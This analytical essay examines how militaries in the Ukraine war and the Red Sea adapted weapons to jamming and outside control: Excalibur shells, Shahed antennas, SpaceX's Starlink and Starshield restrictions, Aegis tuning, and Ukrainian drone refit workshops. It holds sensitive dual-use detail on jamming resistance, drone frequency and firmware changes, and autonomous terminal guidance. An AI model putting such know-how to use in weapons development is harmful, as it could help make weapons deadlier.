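Excalibur is an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS. According to Kyiv Post, it can land within 4 metres of a target up to 50 kilometres away. Kyiv Post also relays the main figures from a confidential Ukrainian report that The New York Times obtained. The report covers nearly 3,000 shells that Ukrainian crews fired on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August, though the August figure is less certain because the data for the later months were incomplete.

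Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, described a much faster fall. In a written statement to Congress in March 2024, which the blog Isegoria (2024) quotes from a press report, he said that Excalibur's hit rate had dropped from 70 to 6 per cent after six weeks, and that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks. But in his testimony he said the fall took "a few months", according to a news article copied into *Ukraine War Thread Part 2*, a discussion on a pilots' forum. The Washington Post's account of the Ukrainian assessments, which the Sun Journal carried, also describes a fall over months. Patt's 70 per cent may come from an earlier period than the Ukrainian data. Even so, more than half of the shells were still hitting in January, at least a month after the first ones in the Ukrainian report, which is hard to reconcile with a two-week peak or a six-week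 collapse.

Ukraine stopped using Excalibur shells in 2023. It also stopped using the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb, a rocket-launched glide bomb with a range of 90 miles, two artillery commanders told The New York Times in an article carried by The Japan Times (2024). Washington had approved money for the bomb in February 2023, and Ukraine was reportedly using it a year later. By then, Russian jamming had made Excalibur ineffective. The bomb had inertial navigation as well as GPS, but this evidently wasn't enough to overcome jamming. Jamming also made Ukraine's HIMARS guided rockets less accurate, according to *Russia's Jamming of American Weapons in Ukraine*.

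According to the Ukrainian assessments, Excalibur "in existing versions has lost its potential", which leaves open whether a redesigned shell would work. Ukrainian gunners could measure the failure and probably guess the cause, but a redesign would have to come from the United States. It would not help the shells already in Ukrainian depots unless somebody could update or refit them.

Russia has had more success with its own weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* reports that antennas with 16 elements have helped Shahed-type drones withstand Ukrainian electronic warfare. Noise from a jammer reaches each element at a slightly different moment, so a processor can combine the signals to cancel noise from that direction. An antenna with *N* elements can generally cancel jammers in *N* − 1 directions,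 so three well-placed jammers can use up the capacity of a four-element antenna, while a 16-element antenna can handle 15.

This explains why Russia kept adding antenna elements as Ukraine learned to counter them. Russia also builds these drones itself and uses thousands a month, so it can put a better antenna into the next batch and use up the old drones within weeks. Ukraine, by contrast, depended on another country's production line for its guided shells.

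### Cutting Russia off from Starlink

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs the satellite internet service Starlink. Both armies used it for ordinary communications because the terminals were small, easy to buy and hard to jam. In January 2026 Russia began fitting terminals to its drones in large numbers, so that pilots could steer them far behind the front. The Institute for the Study of War considers this the main reason Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply routes intensified that month.

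Ukraine's army relied on the same satellites, so jamming or attacking the network was a poor option. The defence ministry asked Musk for help instead. Within a week SpaceX had imposed a speed limit on every terminal in Ukraine, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek newspaper article relaying reporting by the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka. A terminal that moved faster than 72 kilometres an hour lost its connection. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* gives a threshold of 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, just below the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones that Russia was using.

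On 5 February, about ten days after the speed limit by DroneXL's (2026) count, SpaceX disconnected all terminals in Ukraine and the occupied territories that were missing from a Ukrainian registration list. SpaceX could change the setting centrally, but Ukraine had to find out which of the tens of thousands of terminals were its own. Civilians had to take their details to a government service centre, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*. The ministry updated the list only once a day at first, and some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time also lost their connections.

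Ukrainian officials described the effect on Russia as enormous. Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who was by then advising the defence ministry, called it a "disaster" and said that Russian assaults had stopped in many areas. A more cautious source in Ukraine's General Staff said there were fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). A drone operator told The Kyiv Independent that the cut-off "will only buy us a few weeks".

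The cautious accounts better match what happened at the front. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), a weekly review by a Polish state think tank, reports that Russian units switched to older means of communication for several days, which some sources said limited their activity. The review also lists Russian advances near Sloviansk and the capture of the town of Shakhove. Ukraine retook about 77 square miles in the south-east in the days after the cut-off, according to Particle News' *Starlink Whitelist Locks Out Russian Users, Blunting Strikes, Ukraine Says*. These gains were local, however, and OSW notes that Ukrainian sources disagreed about how far the troops had advanced. Nobody has separated the effect of the cut-off from that of other events that week.

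By 9 February Russia was delivering large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front, Beskrestnov said. It also made more use of mesh networks to guide its drones. Four days is very quick for an adaptation cycle, but Russia had only started to distribute the substitute, which was apparently worse than Starlink. Colonelcassad, a Russian military blog, admitted that Russia had nothing as good and complained that the existing Russian dish was slow.

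### A speed limit on Ukraine's drones

The speed limit also applied to Ukraine. From early 2026 its army could use ordinary Starlink mainly for stationary tasks, such as communication between units. For fast drones it relied on Starshield, a military service that SpaceX provides over the same satellites under US government contracts. Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that pilots used Starshield to steer interceptors into jet-powered drones and to strike Russian depots and command posts up to 125 miles behind the front.

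On the night of 13 to 14 October, Starshield terminals began losing their connections. A soldier told Oboronka that one drone battalion first blamed the weather because its ordinary Starlink terminal was still working. By morning the soldiers had found that their other Starshield terminals had failed too, and they warned neighbouring units not to take off. Other units had already lost drones worth millions of dollars in total. Ukraine learned the cause from SpaceX's customer support, which said the service would not work properly at 100 miles an hour or above, according to Financial Express' *Elon Musk defends Starlink restrictions in Ukraine*.

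Some links also failed below the official limit. A Ukrainian corps described connections that dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour, according to *Ukraine accuses SpaceX of crippling drone missions as ties with US worsen* (2026), a Reuters report carried by bdnews24. In 20 seconds, a drone at 120 kilometres an hour flies about 670 metres without its pilot being able to see or steer.

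It is still unclear who ordered the limit. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites two American officials and one other Western official who said the Pentagon had received a message to slow the service. A senior US official denied that President Trump had asked for this. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reports that Musk made the decision after several conversations with administration officials. The two accounts might describe the same conversation, one from the government's side and the other from Musk's, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department had issued no directive.

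Both governments had reason to see the limit as political. At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries. Musk said that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms of service by using it for lethal drone strikes and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole". Beskrestnov replied that Ukraine was "physically unable" to use ordinary Starlink that way because of the earlier speed limit, according to The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026). His answer doesn't rule out the use of ordinary Starlink on slow drones, but it makes Musk's explanation a poor fit for a cap on fast terminals that used a different service.

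An interceptor flying at 160 kilometres an hour can't catch even a propeller-driven Geran-2 from behind, let alone a jet drone. Yet the Institute for the Study of War estimates that the interception rate against jet drones fell by only three percentage points during the October limit. If Russia was launching jet drones at its September rate, about 40 more got through in those 11 days than would have without the limit.

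SpaceX's network was back to normal on 24 October, when the defence ministry measured stable connections above 400 kilometres an hour. The problem returned on 10 November. Ukrainian specialists recorded a limit of 161 kilometres an hour over all Russian-occupied territory but none over Ukrainian-held land, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine seeks explanation on Starshield speed restrictions from US*. SpaceX first said that nothing had changed, but RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* reports that the company then blamed technical issues.

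A technical fault would be unlikely to follow the front line so neatly, although pilots have noticed some randomness. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint as *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, they said they could sometimes reach 125 miles an hour over occupied areas and at other times lost the link at low speed. On 2 December Ukraine's foreign minister said the limits were still in force, according to UA.News' *Sybiga Announced Speed Limits for Starlink in Ukraine*.

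The November limit has mostly hurt strikes on Russian supply lines. Cook reports that some of Ukraine's most-used drones can now fly at only half their former speed. A drone that crosses 200 kilometres of defended territory at 160 kilometres an hour is exposed for 75 minutes, compared with about 37 at 320. Pilots told the Wall Street Journal that they now needed more drones for each target because of Russian fire and broken connections. Fakti.bg's *Starshield restrictions lead to Ukrainian drone losses* relays a similar account from two Ukrainian officers, who told The Kyiv Independent that some missions had suffered extremely heavy losses. Neither the pilots nor the officers gave loss rates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

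Replacing Starshield is slow because every alternative has drawbacks. Mobile-phone networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam. Mesh networks need expensive equipment and often delay the video. An Israeli satellite service, HiSKY, works even over Russia, but specialists must be present during missions, which makes it impractical for daily flights. Many drones also must go back to the manufacturer before they can use another network.

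The drones had lost a permission they needed, and no redesign at the front could restore it. Russia did not cause this setback, and the drones, pilots and tactics were as good in November as they had been in September. Ukraine already had reason to worry about this, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that Musk had switched off terminals during Ukrainian operations in 2022 and 2023. Ukraine kept adding Starlink to its equipment anyway because nothing else was as cheap or available.

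### From 40 days to 48 hours in the Red Sea

The Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls much of Yemen, began firing drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea in October 2023. Defense One (2025) reports that they attacked US Navy warships about 170 times and merchant ships about 140 times over the next 15 months. American destroyers defended themselves and other ships with Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar to its missiles.

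How well Aegis works depends partly on its settings. If the radar shows every faint echo, the crew has to sort drones from birds and waves, but filtering out small, slow objects may hide a drone. After an attack, the crew knows what appeared on its screens but often can't tell what the radar discarded, or whether a different setting would have shown the drone earlier. Finding out takes recordings, software tools and people with time to use them.

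The Navy sent these recordings to its Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center in California, which develops tactics for surface ships. One destroyer, USS Mason, sent about five terabytes, according to USNI News' *Red Sea Combat Experience Helping Refine Surface Warfare Education, Say Navy Leaders* (2024). C4ISRNET (2024) reports that specialists at the centre examined the engagements and advised ships on how to tune their radars. The centre led the work, and Lockheed Martin helped develop the software updates, according to Navy Times (2024). The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency also took part. Officers from the carrier Eisenhower's strike group told Janes that people on the ships helped with the analysis too.

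Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said in January 2025 that retrieving and analysing the data took "about 40 days" after the first engagement. By the time he spoke, it took 48 hours, plus a few more for final checks. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which quotes him, says the Navy no longer had to send physical tapes of Aegis data around the world. Much of the time saved therefore seems to have come from moving the recordings faster, and it's unclear how much came from quicker analysis.

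The 48 hours don't include writing new software. In 2024 Captain Matt Erdner, who managed the Aegis missile defence programme, told Aviation Week that fixes reached the fleet in two weeks to three months. Ships already in the region got them first. A new radar setting or tactic could reach a ship much sooner because nobody had to write code. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy head of US Central Command, said that USS Stockdale, helped by analysts ashore, had adjusted its radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before it came under attack.

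Navy officials said in January 2025 that they had used this feedback loop 55 times in 15 months, or about once for every three attacks on a US warship, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks*. The Navy also used the lessons to train crews that had not yet deployed. In *Navy Leaders Say Faster Training Is Key Lesson Learned* (2025), Rear Admiral Joseph Cahill calls the new habit of reviewing recordings the surface fleet's most important change in 20 years and compares it to what naval aviators already did.

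Wade, the rear admiral who then commanded the centre in California, wrote in 2017 that earlier attacks in the Red Sea had shown that ships needed to record more data for analysis ashore. More than six years later, the first analysis still took 40 days. Regular attacks probably did more to speed up the analysis than the Navy's earlier recognition of the problem.

All these figures come from naval officers describing their own success, and they measure how fast the Navy learned, not how many more drones a ship shot down because of a new setting. The Houthis were also less capable than Russia, with far less ability to jam the links that carried data and updates, so the Navy's 48 hours might be hard to repeat in a larger war.

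### Who could make the change

The organisations that could fix these systems were not always the ones that suffered when they failed:

| Case | Who noticed the failure | Who could change the system | Time to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur, 2023 | Ukrainian gunners and analysts | US manufacturer and government | Ukraine gave up the shells |
| Russian drones on Starlink, early 2026 | Ukrainian defence ministry | SpaceX | A week for the speed limit, about ten more days for the registration list |
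| Starshield limit, October 2026 | Ukrainian drone crews | SpaceX or the US government | Ten days until service returned |
| Houthi attacks, 2023–2025 | Ships' crews and analysts ashore | US Navy, Missile Defense Agency and Lockheed Martin | Hours for some settings, two weeks to three months for software |

Control over the equipment mattered more than distance. The Navy's ships in the Red Sea were far from California, but the Navy owned them, could order its analysts to study them, and could require its contractor to help. A Ukrainian drone unit with a working internet connection could reach SpaceX's customer support online. Ukrainian crews had found the fault with their Starshield terminals by the first morning, but this helped them little because they had no right to change the setting.

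Central control also made SpaceX's changes fast. The company could alter the rules for every terminal at once, without anybody at the front opening a case or loading a file. Aegis updates went to deployed ships first and to the rest later. A slower rollout gives engineers a chance to catch mistakes before they affect everyone. In July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down worldwide and cut off the whole Ukrainian front for almost two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *Pana globală Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ale Ucrainei*. Ukrainian commanders postponed several combat operations that night.

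## The people who retune, repair and redesign drones

A Ukrainian brigade can change almost everything inside an FPV drone. Most of these drones leave the factory fully assembled, but soldiers in workshops near the front open many of them up to replace radios and cameras and load new software.

### One drone, from delivery to launch

The Korsar battalion of Ukraine's 38th Marine Brigade has a workshop of this kind. In 2026, one of its technicians, call sign "Manuti", told ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency, that serious factory defects had become rare. Almost every drone still needs changes to suit the battalion's missions and its part of the front.

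The work starts with an inspection. *From repair to innovation*, an article from about 2024 on the Ukrainian site Texty, describes the workshop of an attack-drone company called Taisra. If its engineers know the manufacturer, they can check a drone's video, controls and motors in five minutes or less. They have to test-fly drones from unfamiliar manufacturers in a field. Loading the car, setting up a ground station, flying 15 to 20 drones and packing up takes half a day.

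Engineers also have to sort the drones. In the International Legion for the Defence of Ukraine, where foreigners serve alongside Ukrainians, they sort them by size, control frequency and video frequency, according to the Legion's *How FPV drones are prepared for combat missions*. Seven-inch drones that send video at 5.8 gigahertz go in a different group from those that use 1.2 gigahertz. A drone in the wrong group could reach a pilot whose goggles can't receive its picture.

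Manuti's own job is the firmware, the software stored on the drone's circuit boards. Among other things it keeps the drone steady, by comparing how the drone is turning with how the pilot wants it to turn. The difference is the error, and the firmware corrects it with a standard formula:

correction = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of the error

If P, one of the three PID settings, is too high, the drone overcorrects and shakes, and if it is too low, the drone responds sluggishly. The right PID values depend on the drone's frame, motors and weight, so firmware that suits one model can make another hard to fly. Manuti says Ukrainian and Russian FPV drones often have similar hardware and differ mainly in software and frequencies.

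Other changes need a soldering iron. Serhii, who sold equipment before the war and now works in the 14th Brigade's Sapsan battalion, described typical orders to Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe. If pilots need night drones and the workshop has only daytime ones, the technicians swap in night cameras from their own stock. To change a drone's frequency, they replace a whole assembly. At Taisra, changing frequencies and settings, moving the antenna and fitting propellers takes 15 to 30 minutes per drone. Zaichyky's *About the drone workshop that helps to destroy the russians* gives 30 minutes to an hour for a repair in another unit's workshop, where the usual job is changing the control or video channel.

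The Legion's engineers then flight-test the drones for range and carrying capacity. They also check that the propellers turn the right way, because a drone with one turning backwards flips over on take-off. Sapsan's technicians load a drone with twice the weight it will have to carry, so that the pilot doesn't have to think about its limits. After a few days of tests the drones go to the front, and the pilots' recordings come back to the workshop.

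These recordings help the engineers find faults. A Taisra pilot called Smoke came back from a three-day mission with a video of drones that kept crashing. Dmytro, an engineer, suspected the video controller and fixed the problem in an hour. Sending the batch back to the manufacturer would have taken two days each way. Taisra's pilots also noticed that Russian troops were locating their launch sites from the strong signal a drone sent at take-off, so they asked for a way to change the signal's strength in flight. The engineers looked the problem up online, changed the code and loaded it onto every drone.

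Many workshops along the front have only three, five or ten people, Radio Svoboda reports. In the Korsar workshop, one person assembles and solders, another looks after the relays and ground equipment, and Manuti handles firmware and tests. Manuti had been a radio technician and repaired helicopters, and the brigade picked the others from soldiers who already understood electronics and could solder. Technicians elsewhere include a former electrician and, according to dev.ua's *The most interesting thing is that a dead bird comes to life*, a social-media marketer who now repairs drones in the 25th Brigade's mobile workshop.

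They work long days, 12 to 14 hours at Taisra. When Texty visited, the army had no official post for drone engineers. The 423rd Separate Unmanned Systems Battalion has advertised for a technician on an army recruitment site (*Technician, Drone Workshop, "DRSG" UAS Platoon*), which suggests that the job is now at least recognised.

Spirit of America, an American charity, reports in *From improvisation to innovation* that more than 2,000 drones passed through a workshop in Ukraine's Third Army Corps for repair or upgrade in one month of 2026. Soldiers there had been buying tools and spare parts with their own money until the charity equipped the workshop. The charity also says that nearly 80 per cent of drones need modification, but one passage applies this figure to interceptors and another to all Ukrainian drones.

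### Two thousand outdated drones a month

The Ukrainian state buys drones in batches of 10,000 to 20,000. By the time a batch reaches the front, Russian jammers may already cover its frequency. When they do, thousands of working drones sit in warehouses because their pilots would lose the video feed. TechRadar's *The second life of drones* reports that a frequency stayed usable for about six months in 2023 and now lasts three months, or less in some areas.

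Pilots first dealt with this by bartering in military chat rooms, where crews offered drones with jammed frequencies to units in places where those frequencies still worked. Some units had hundreds of useless drones and traded them for scarce parts, such as up-to-date video transmitters. ReDrone grew out of this exchange. It is a workshop that replaces the old transmitters with ones on less heavily jammed frequencies. If a drone has a poor airframe or a defective fibre-optic spool, the staff strip it for motors, controllers and other parts.

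ReDrone belongs to the Sternenko Community Foundation, a charity that the activist Serhiy Sternenko set up in January 2025. It grew out of a team of five volunteers and had bought 245,831 FPV drones by 9 December 2025, according to the foundation's *About us* page. It calls itself the largest non-state supplier of these drones.

TechRadar credits its figures to another outlet, Defender Media. It says ReDrone refits up to 2,000 drones a month, or 24,000 a year, but elsewhere it says over a thousand a month. The 2,000 is probably a good month's output, and the annual figure 12 times that. The Sternenko Community Foundation's *ReDrone* page describes the same problem, that drones don't match the conditions in a unit's sector and units have no time to modify them. It gives no figures to confirm ReDrone's output or how long frequencies last.

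In 2025 Sternenko estimated that about 60 per cent of the FPV drones bought by the state were unusable or needed serious modification, dev.ua's *Enormous corruption or blind stupidity* reports. The state was buying two million, so that would be 1.2 million drones, and ReDrone could refit 2 per cent of them in a year at its best rate. Sternenko raises money by offering an alternative to state supply, which gives him a reason to make it look bad. But TAF Industries, which sells drones to the state, said much the same about delays. According to the company, any drone that reaches the army three to six months late needs further work, and it upgrades its own older Kolibri drones free of charge.

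A simple model shows why a shorter frequency lifetime does so much damage. Suppose a manufacturer fixes the frequency of a batch on a certain day. The batch arrives *L* months later, and units use it up evenly over the next *S* months. If the frequency works for *T* months from the day the manufacturer chose it, the share of drones used while it still works is:

share = (*T* − *L*) ÷ *S*

The share can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. The model assumes that all the drones use the same frequency, that it works perfectly until month *T* and then fails everywhere at once, and that nobody refits the drones.

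With a delivery delay of two months and four months of use, units fly the drones between month two and month six. A frequency that lasts six months covers the whole period. One that lasts three months covers only the first month of the four, so the share drops from 100 to 25 per cent. Halving the lifetime has removed three-quarters of the useful drones. The result also depends heavily on the delay:

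| Delivery delay, with use spread over 4 months | Frequency lasts 6 months | Frequency lasts 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 50% |
| 2 months | 100% | 25% |
| 3 months | 75% | 0% |
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |

Sternenko says that deliveries take from one to six months. If delivery times were spread evenly over that range and frequencies stayed usable for three months, 60 per cent of the drones would be out of date on arrival. This matches Sternenko's own figure, but partly by chance, because his figure also includes badly made drones.

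In the 25 per cent case, a batch of 10,000 leaves 7,500 drones to refit. At 2,000 a month, ReDrone would need almost four months to refit them, longer than the new frequency would last, so it has to send drones out as it finishes them. The state could avoid much of this work by ordering 2,500 drones a month and letting the manufacturer choose a fresh frequency each time. Units would then use up each batch in one month and, if the delay were still two months, would fly every drone while its frequency still worked.

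The barter worked because, in practice, frequencies don't fail everywhere on the same day. If half the drones in the example went to sectors where the frequency lasted six months and half to sectors where it lasted three, the share would be 62.5 per cent. A civilian pilot who flies reconnaissance missions told Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (*Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*, 2025) that outdated models were still useful in "easier" sectors, where the Russians put up less resistance.

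### How a fix reaches other units

When one workshop solves a problem, its technicians can pass the solution directly to other units as a file, a drawing for a 3D printer or advice. "Everyone knows everyone, we set up a group chat and then find a solution," a drone instructor told Matlack and colleagues, who interviewed 12 people in Kyiv in 2024. Solutions also spread through manufacturers, but more slowly. Manuti's workshop reports faults to drone makers, who can correct some of them in later batches. These corrections reach units whose technicians aren't in the right chat, but only when the next batch arrives.

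Both ways work badly if every unit has different drones. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of its military since 2024, operate more than 250 models, according to OSW's *Game of drones* (2025). A code change written for one model may not run on another, and a printed antenna mount may not fit. If an engineer needed two days per model to adapt and test a fix, 250 models would take 500 working days and five would take ten. Manuti considers the number of models and configurations the biggest problem in Ukrainian drone production. He would pick a few of the best and build many more of them.

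The variety comes from how the industry grew. OSW counts 41 new firms registered in aircraft production in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025, and attributes almost all of the growth to drones. Many other makers aren't firms. Zarembo and Csernatoni (2024), in *Civil Society as Arms Producer*, had to build a database of commercial and non-profit drone makers to trace how they developed. A former barista runs a volunteer workshop in Kyiv that makes about 100 attack drones a month, according to OPB's *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025).

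Having many makers also protects Ukraine, because Russia can't destroy the industry by hitting a few factories with missiles or stop 250 models with one countermeasure. If every drone used the same radio, one good jammer design would threaten them all. TechRadar's article suggests standard connectors, so pilots could move a transmitter between drones without a full workshop refit. This would keep most of the benefit of variety, because drones with the same connector can still carry different radios. The article also recommends shared standards for frequency bands, which seems riskier because it would help Russian jamming crews decide where to concentrate their power.

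The government finds new designs mainly through Brave1, the defence technology programme that ran the interceptor competition. Since 2023, Brave1 has given developers grants and helped them test prototypes with soldiers. It can make a promising design known, but the army still has to buy it in quantity, and Ukraine has kept changing its purchasing process.

In December 2024 new rules required suppliers to certify their drones against technical standards, partly to deal with the many different models. OSW found that the rules lengthened procurement, delayed urgently needed drones and created new openings for corruption. In June 2025 the defence ministry launched DOT-Chain Defence, an online system through which brigades in key sectors order FPV drones directly from selected manufacturers, at first only a dozen or so. A brigade that chooses its own drones can ask for frequencies that currently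 work in its sector, which shortens *L* in the frequency model. Sternenko complains that under the older arrangement the General Staff told the ministry which models to buy.

Local buying has its own problems. Purchasers without combat experience often choose the cheapest offer, TechRadar reports, and manufacturers with large contracts may never hear from the soldiers who use their drones. According to OSW, only 15.4 billion of the 114 billion hryvnias in state drone contracts in 2024 went through open tenders, and the secrecy around the rest has led to abuses. The Sternenko foundation makes manufacturers replace defective drones for free, and the state could require the same.

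### Rubikon and the Russian workshops

Russia relies more on central decisions. Its defence ministry set up Rubikon, a centre for drone warfare, in 2024. Rubikon has its own combat crews, trains other units and works on new equipment, so the people who notice a problem belong to the same organisation as those who develop a solution and teach it. The ministry can also send Rubikon where it is most needed. According to OSW, Rubikon was one of the elite units with fibre-optic drones that moved to critical sectors such as Pokrovsk and Toretsk after the fighting in Kursk. OSW says these units played a significant role in Russia's gains in the Donetsk region.

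Russia's central purchasing worked best with fibre-optic drones. Ukraine had built them early but, according to OSW, its forces dropped the idea in favour of drones with AI guidance, and Russia was the first to field fibre-optic drones in quantity. But Russia's central system had failed over Barashkov's encrypted radio link. A central buyer's choices, good or bad, apply to the entire army, whereas in Ukraine a brigade or charity can sometimes buy what the ministry has turned down.

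The contrast is smaller outside procurement. In July 2026 Zvezda (2026), the Russian defence ministry's television channel, showed a workshop near the front where technicians assemble drones, load firmware, adjust frequencies and wind fibre onto spools by hand or with simple machines. The staff taught themselves. "We'll watch something here, read something there," says a squad commander who used to drive a forklift truck. Russian civilians also build drones. A volunteer in the Vladimir region takes about three hours to make one, according to 33live.ru (2026), a local news site.

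Russian workshops also reuse Ukrainian drones. RBC-Ukraine describes a laboratory in occupied Donetsk with separate groups for taking captured drones apart, changing their firmware and assembling new ones. The people who assemble them also train pilots straight away. RBC-Ukraine suggests the laboratory could meet a quarter of Russia's needs, but that estimate is based on Russia launching only a little over 1,000 attack drones a week. Ukrainian interceptors alone brought down more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, so the true share must be far smaller.

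### Attacks on crews and technicians

Drone operators are now among Russia's main targets, UNITED24 Media reports, and hunting them is one of Rubikon's specialities. Several of the changes pilots request from their workshops are meant to keep the pilots alive. Taisra's adjustable signal makes a launch site harder to find. The International Legion uses a program its soldiers call a "curtain", which blocks the video signal during takeoff so that anyone intercepting the video can't see where the crew is. Matlack and colleagues report that on difficult sectors, Ukrainian units keep FPV drones in the air just to protect reconnaissance crews from Russian drones.

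Workshops also lose people. Dmytro lists deaths and injuries, broken masts and faulty equipment among the things that interrupt his work. When a technician in a team of five dies, the unit may lose the only person who understands its firmware, and the others have to relearn what that person knew before they can fix new problems.

Technicians far from the front have to hide, too. The volunteers whom OPB visited in Kyiv cover their windows with paper. A Ukrainian drone pilot told Matlack and colleagues that experts avoid gathering in large numbers for security reasons. Small hidden workshops are safer than factories but slower, since people do more of the work by hand. Experts who can't meet have to share their fixes by chat, which works well for sending files but makes soldering techniques harder to teach.

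Sternenko survived an attempt on his life on 1 May 2025, and police arrested a suspect. In an interview with LB.ua (2025), he blamed Russia but said he was attacked for being Ukrainian, not for who he was individually. The attack may well have been connected to his drones, but the interview doesn't establish that.

### How many people stand behind a pilot

"Everyone praises the drone pilot," the commander of the Sapsan battalion told Radio Svoboda, but he calls the pilot only the last link. Neither army publishes a count of the other links, but the reported working times allow a rough estimate:

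| Task | Source | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a drone from a known maker | *From repair to innovation* | up to 5 minutes |
| New frequency, settings, antenna position and propellers | *From repair to innovation* | 15–30 minutes |
| Repair, usually a new control or video channel | Zaichyky | 30–60 minutes |
| Field test of drones from an unknown maker | *From repair to innovation* | half a day for 15–20 drones |
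| Building a drone by hand | 33live.ru | about 3 hours |

If a technician works 300 hours a month (25 days of 12 hours), checking and refitting 1,000 drones a month takes one to three people, at 20 minutes to an hour per drone. If all the drones came from unfamiliar manufacturers, field tests by teams of two would occupy two or three more. Assembling 1,000 drones at three hours each takes ten people. Ukrinform's *Manufacturer of "home" drones* describes an experienced volunteer who assembles four a day, which also comes to ten people, not counting firmware and testing. The Kyiv volunteers are slower. OPB's reporter found three people at their desks for an output of 100 drones a month, which is equivalent to 30 people for 1,000.

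That makes roughly 11 to 36 people for every thousand drones a month. Factories probably need fewer for assembly, because they divide the work and use machines. The workshop estimate fits the other evidence better. OSW says a brigade needs about 2,500 FPV drones a month, although brigades use only several hundred. By the workshop estimate, a brigade with 2,500 drones a month would need 3 to 15 technicians, which is close to the teams of three to ten that Radio Svoboda describes.

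The number of people supporting each pilot depends on how many drones the pilot uses. If each pilot uses 50 a month, a thousand drones supply 20 pilots for a month, and each pilot has between half a person and two people building and preparing drones. A crew like the ones that fly interceptors adds two or three more, so about three to five people support each pilot. This is a minimum, because it leaves out the people who make motors and batteries, drive the drones to the front, train pilots or find targets. A senior Ukrainian commander told Matlack and colleagues that 80 per cent of the people involved in the war are civilians, or four for every soldier. His figure was an impression rather than a count, but it shows how many people the army's own staffing tables leave out. The usual price of an FPV drone, about $500, also omits much of this work, because many volunteers charge nothing for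 their labour.

Across the whole army, the specialised group is small. OSW expected Ukraine to build more than two million FPV drones in 2025, about 170,000 a month. Checking and refitting all of them would take between 170 and 1,000 technicians. Using Molloy's count of 4.5 million FPV drones, the work would take roughly twice as many technicians. Even then the group would be smaller than a typical brigade, and its members would be hard to replace.

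The people who retune, repair and redesign drones spend very little of their time on new ideas. Dmytro found and fixed the faulty video controller in an hour. If loading a code change took five minutes per drone, a technician would need 83 hours to update a thousand of them. Faster design would therefore speed up only a small part of the work, unless the drones could also update themselves.

### Designs that last

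Some drone designs stay useful for years rather than going out of date within months. One is the Vampire, a heavy Ukrainian multirotor bomber. Russian soldiers call it Baba Yaga, after a witch in Slavic folklore, because it comes at night. According to Euromaidan Press, it carries a thermal camera, drops up to four munitions and flies home. Taisra's soldiers were already using Vampires when Texty visited in about 2024. In May 2026 RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency, showed a Russian workshop repairing a shot-down Vampire for its own use, which is good evidence that the design was still useful.

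The Russians loaded their own firmware onto the drone and 3D-printed a new release mechanism before flying it. Taisra sends its faulty Vampires back to the manufacturer, even for software problems, because the drones are too complex for a front-line workshop to repair. A Vampire from 2026 may therefore have little in common with one from 2024 beyond its frame and name. No public record shows which parts changed and when.

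It has probably lasted partly because it is large and reusable. A large drone has room for a better radio or an extra antenna, and because it comes back, technicians can refit the same aircraft many times. An FPV drone usually destroys itself on its first successful mission. The other long-lived designs have changed in similar ways. Russia kept the Geran-2's airframe but added more and more antennas, and TAF's Kolibri drones from 2024 went back into use with new communications.

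Frames therefore last for years, while radios and firmware may last only months. Molloy's phrase "continuous modification" describes this better than "constant redesign". Most of the modification is routine work, such as replacing transmitters, and involves no design. Both phrases fit less well on the "easier" sectors, where old models remain useful with little or no modification because few Russian jammers or drones are working against them. If Russia moved Rubikon's crews to one of those sectors, the Ukrainian pilots there would soon need the workshops too.

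## Machine vision as an answer to jamming

Technicians can change a drone's radio frequency to one the enemy isn't jamming yet. Machine vision, software that follows or recognises things in a camera image, lets the drone fly part of the way without a radio link. Engineers use it for terminal guidance, which steers the drone into its target, and for visual navigation, which replaces satellite signals on the way to it.

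### From lock-on to impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew an FPV drone towards a car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car on his screen, and when a red flash showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick. The drone flew itself to the car. The company's system takes over for the last 500 metres, which is about 18 seconds of flight at 100 kilometres an hour.

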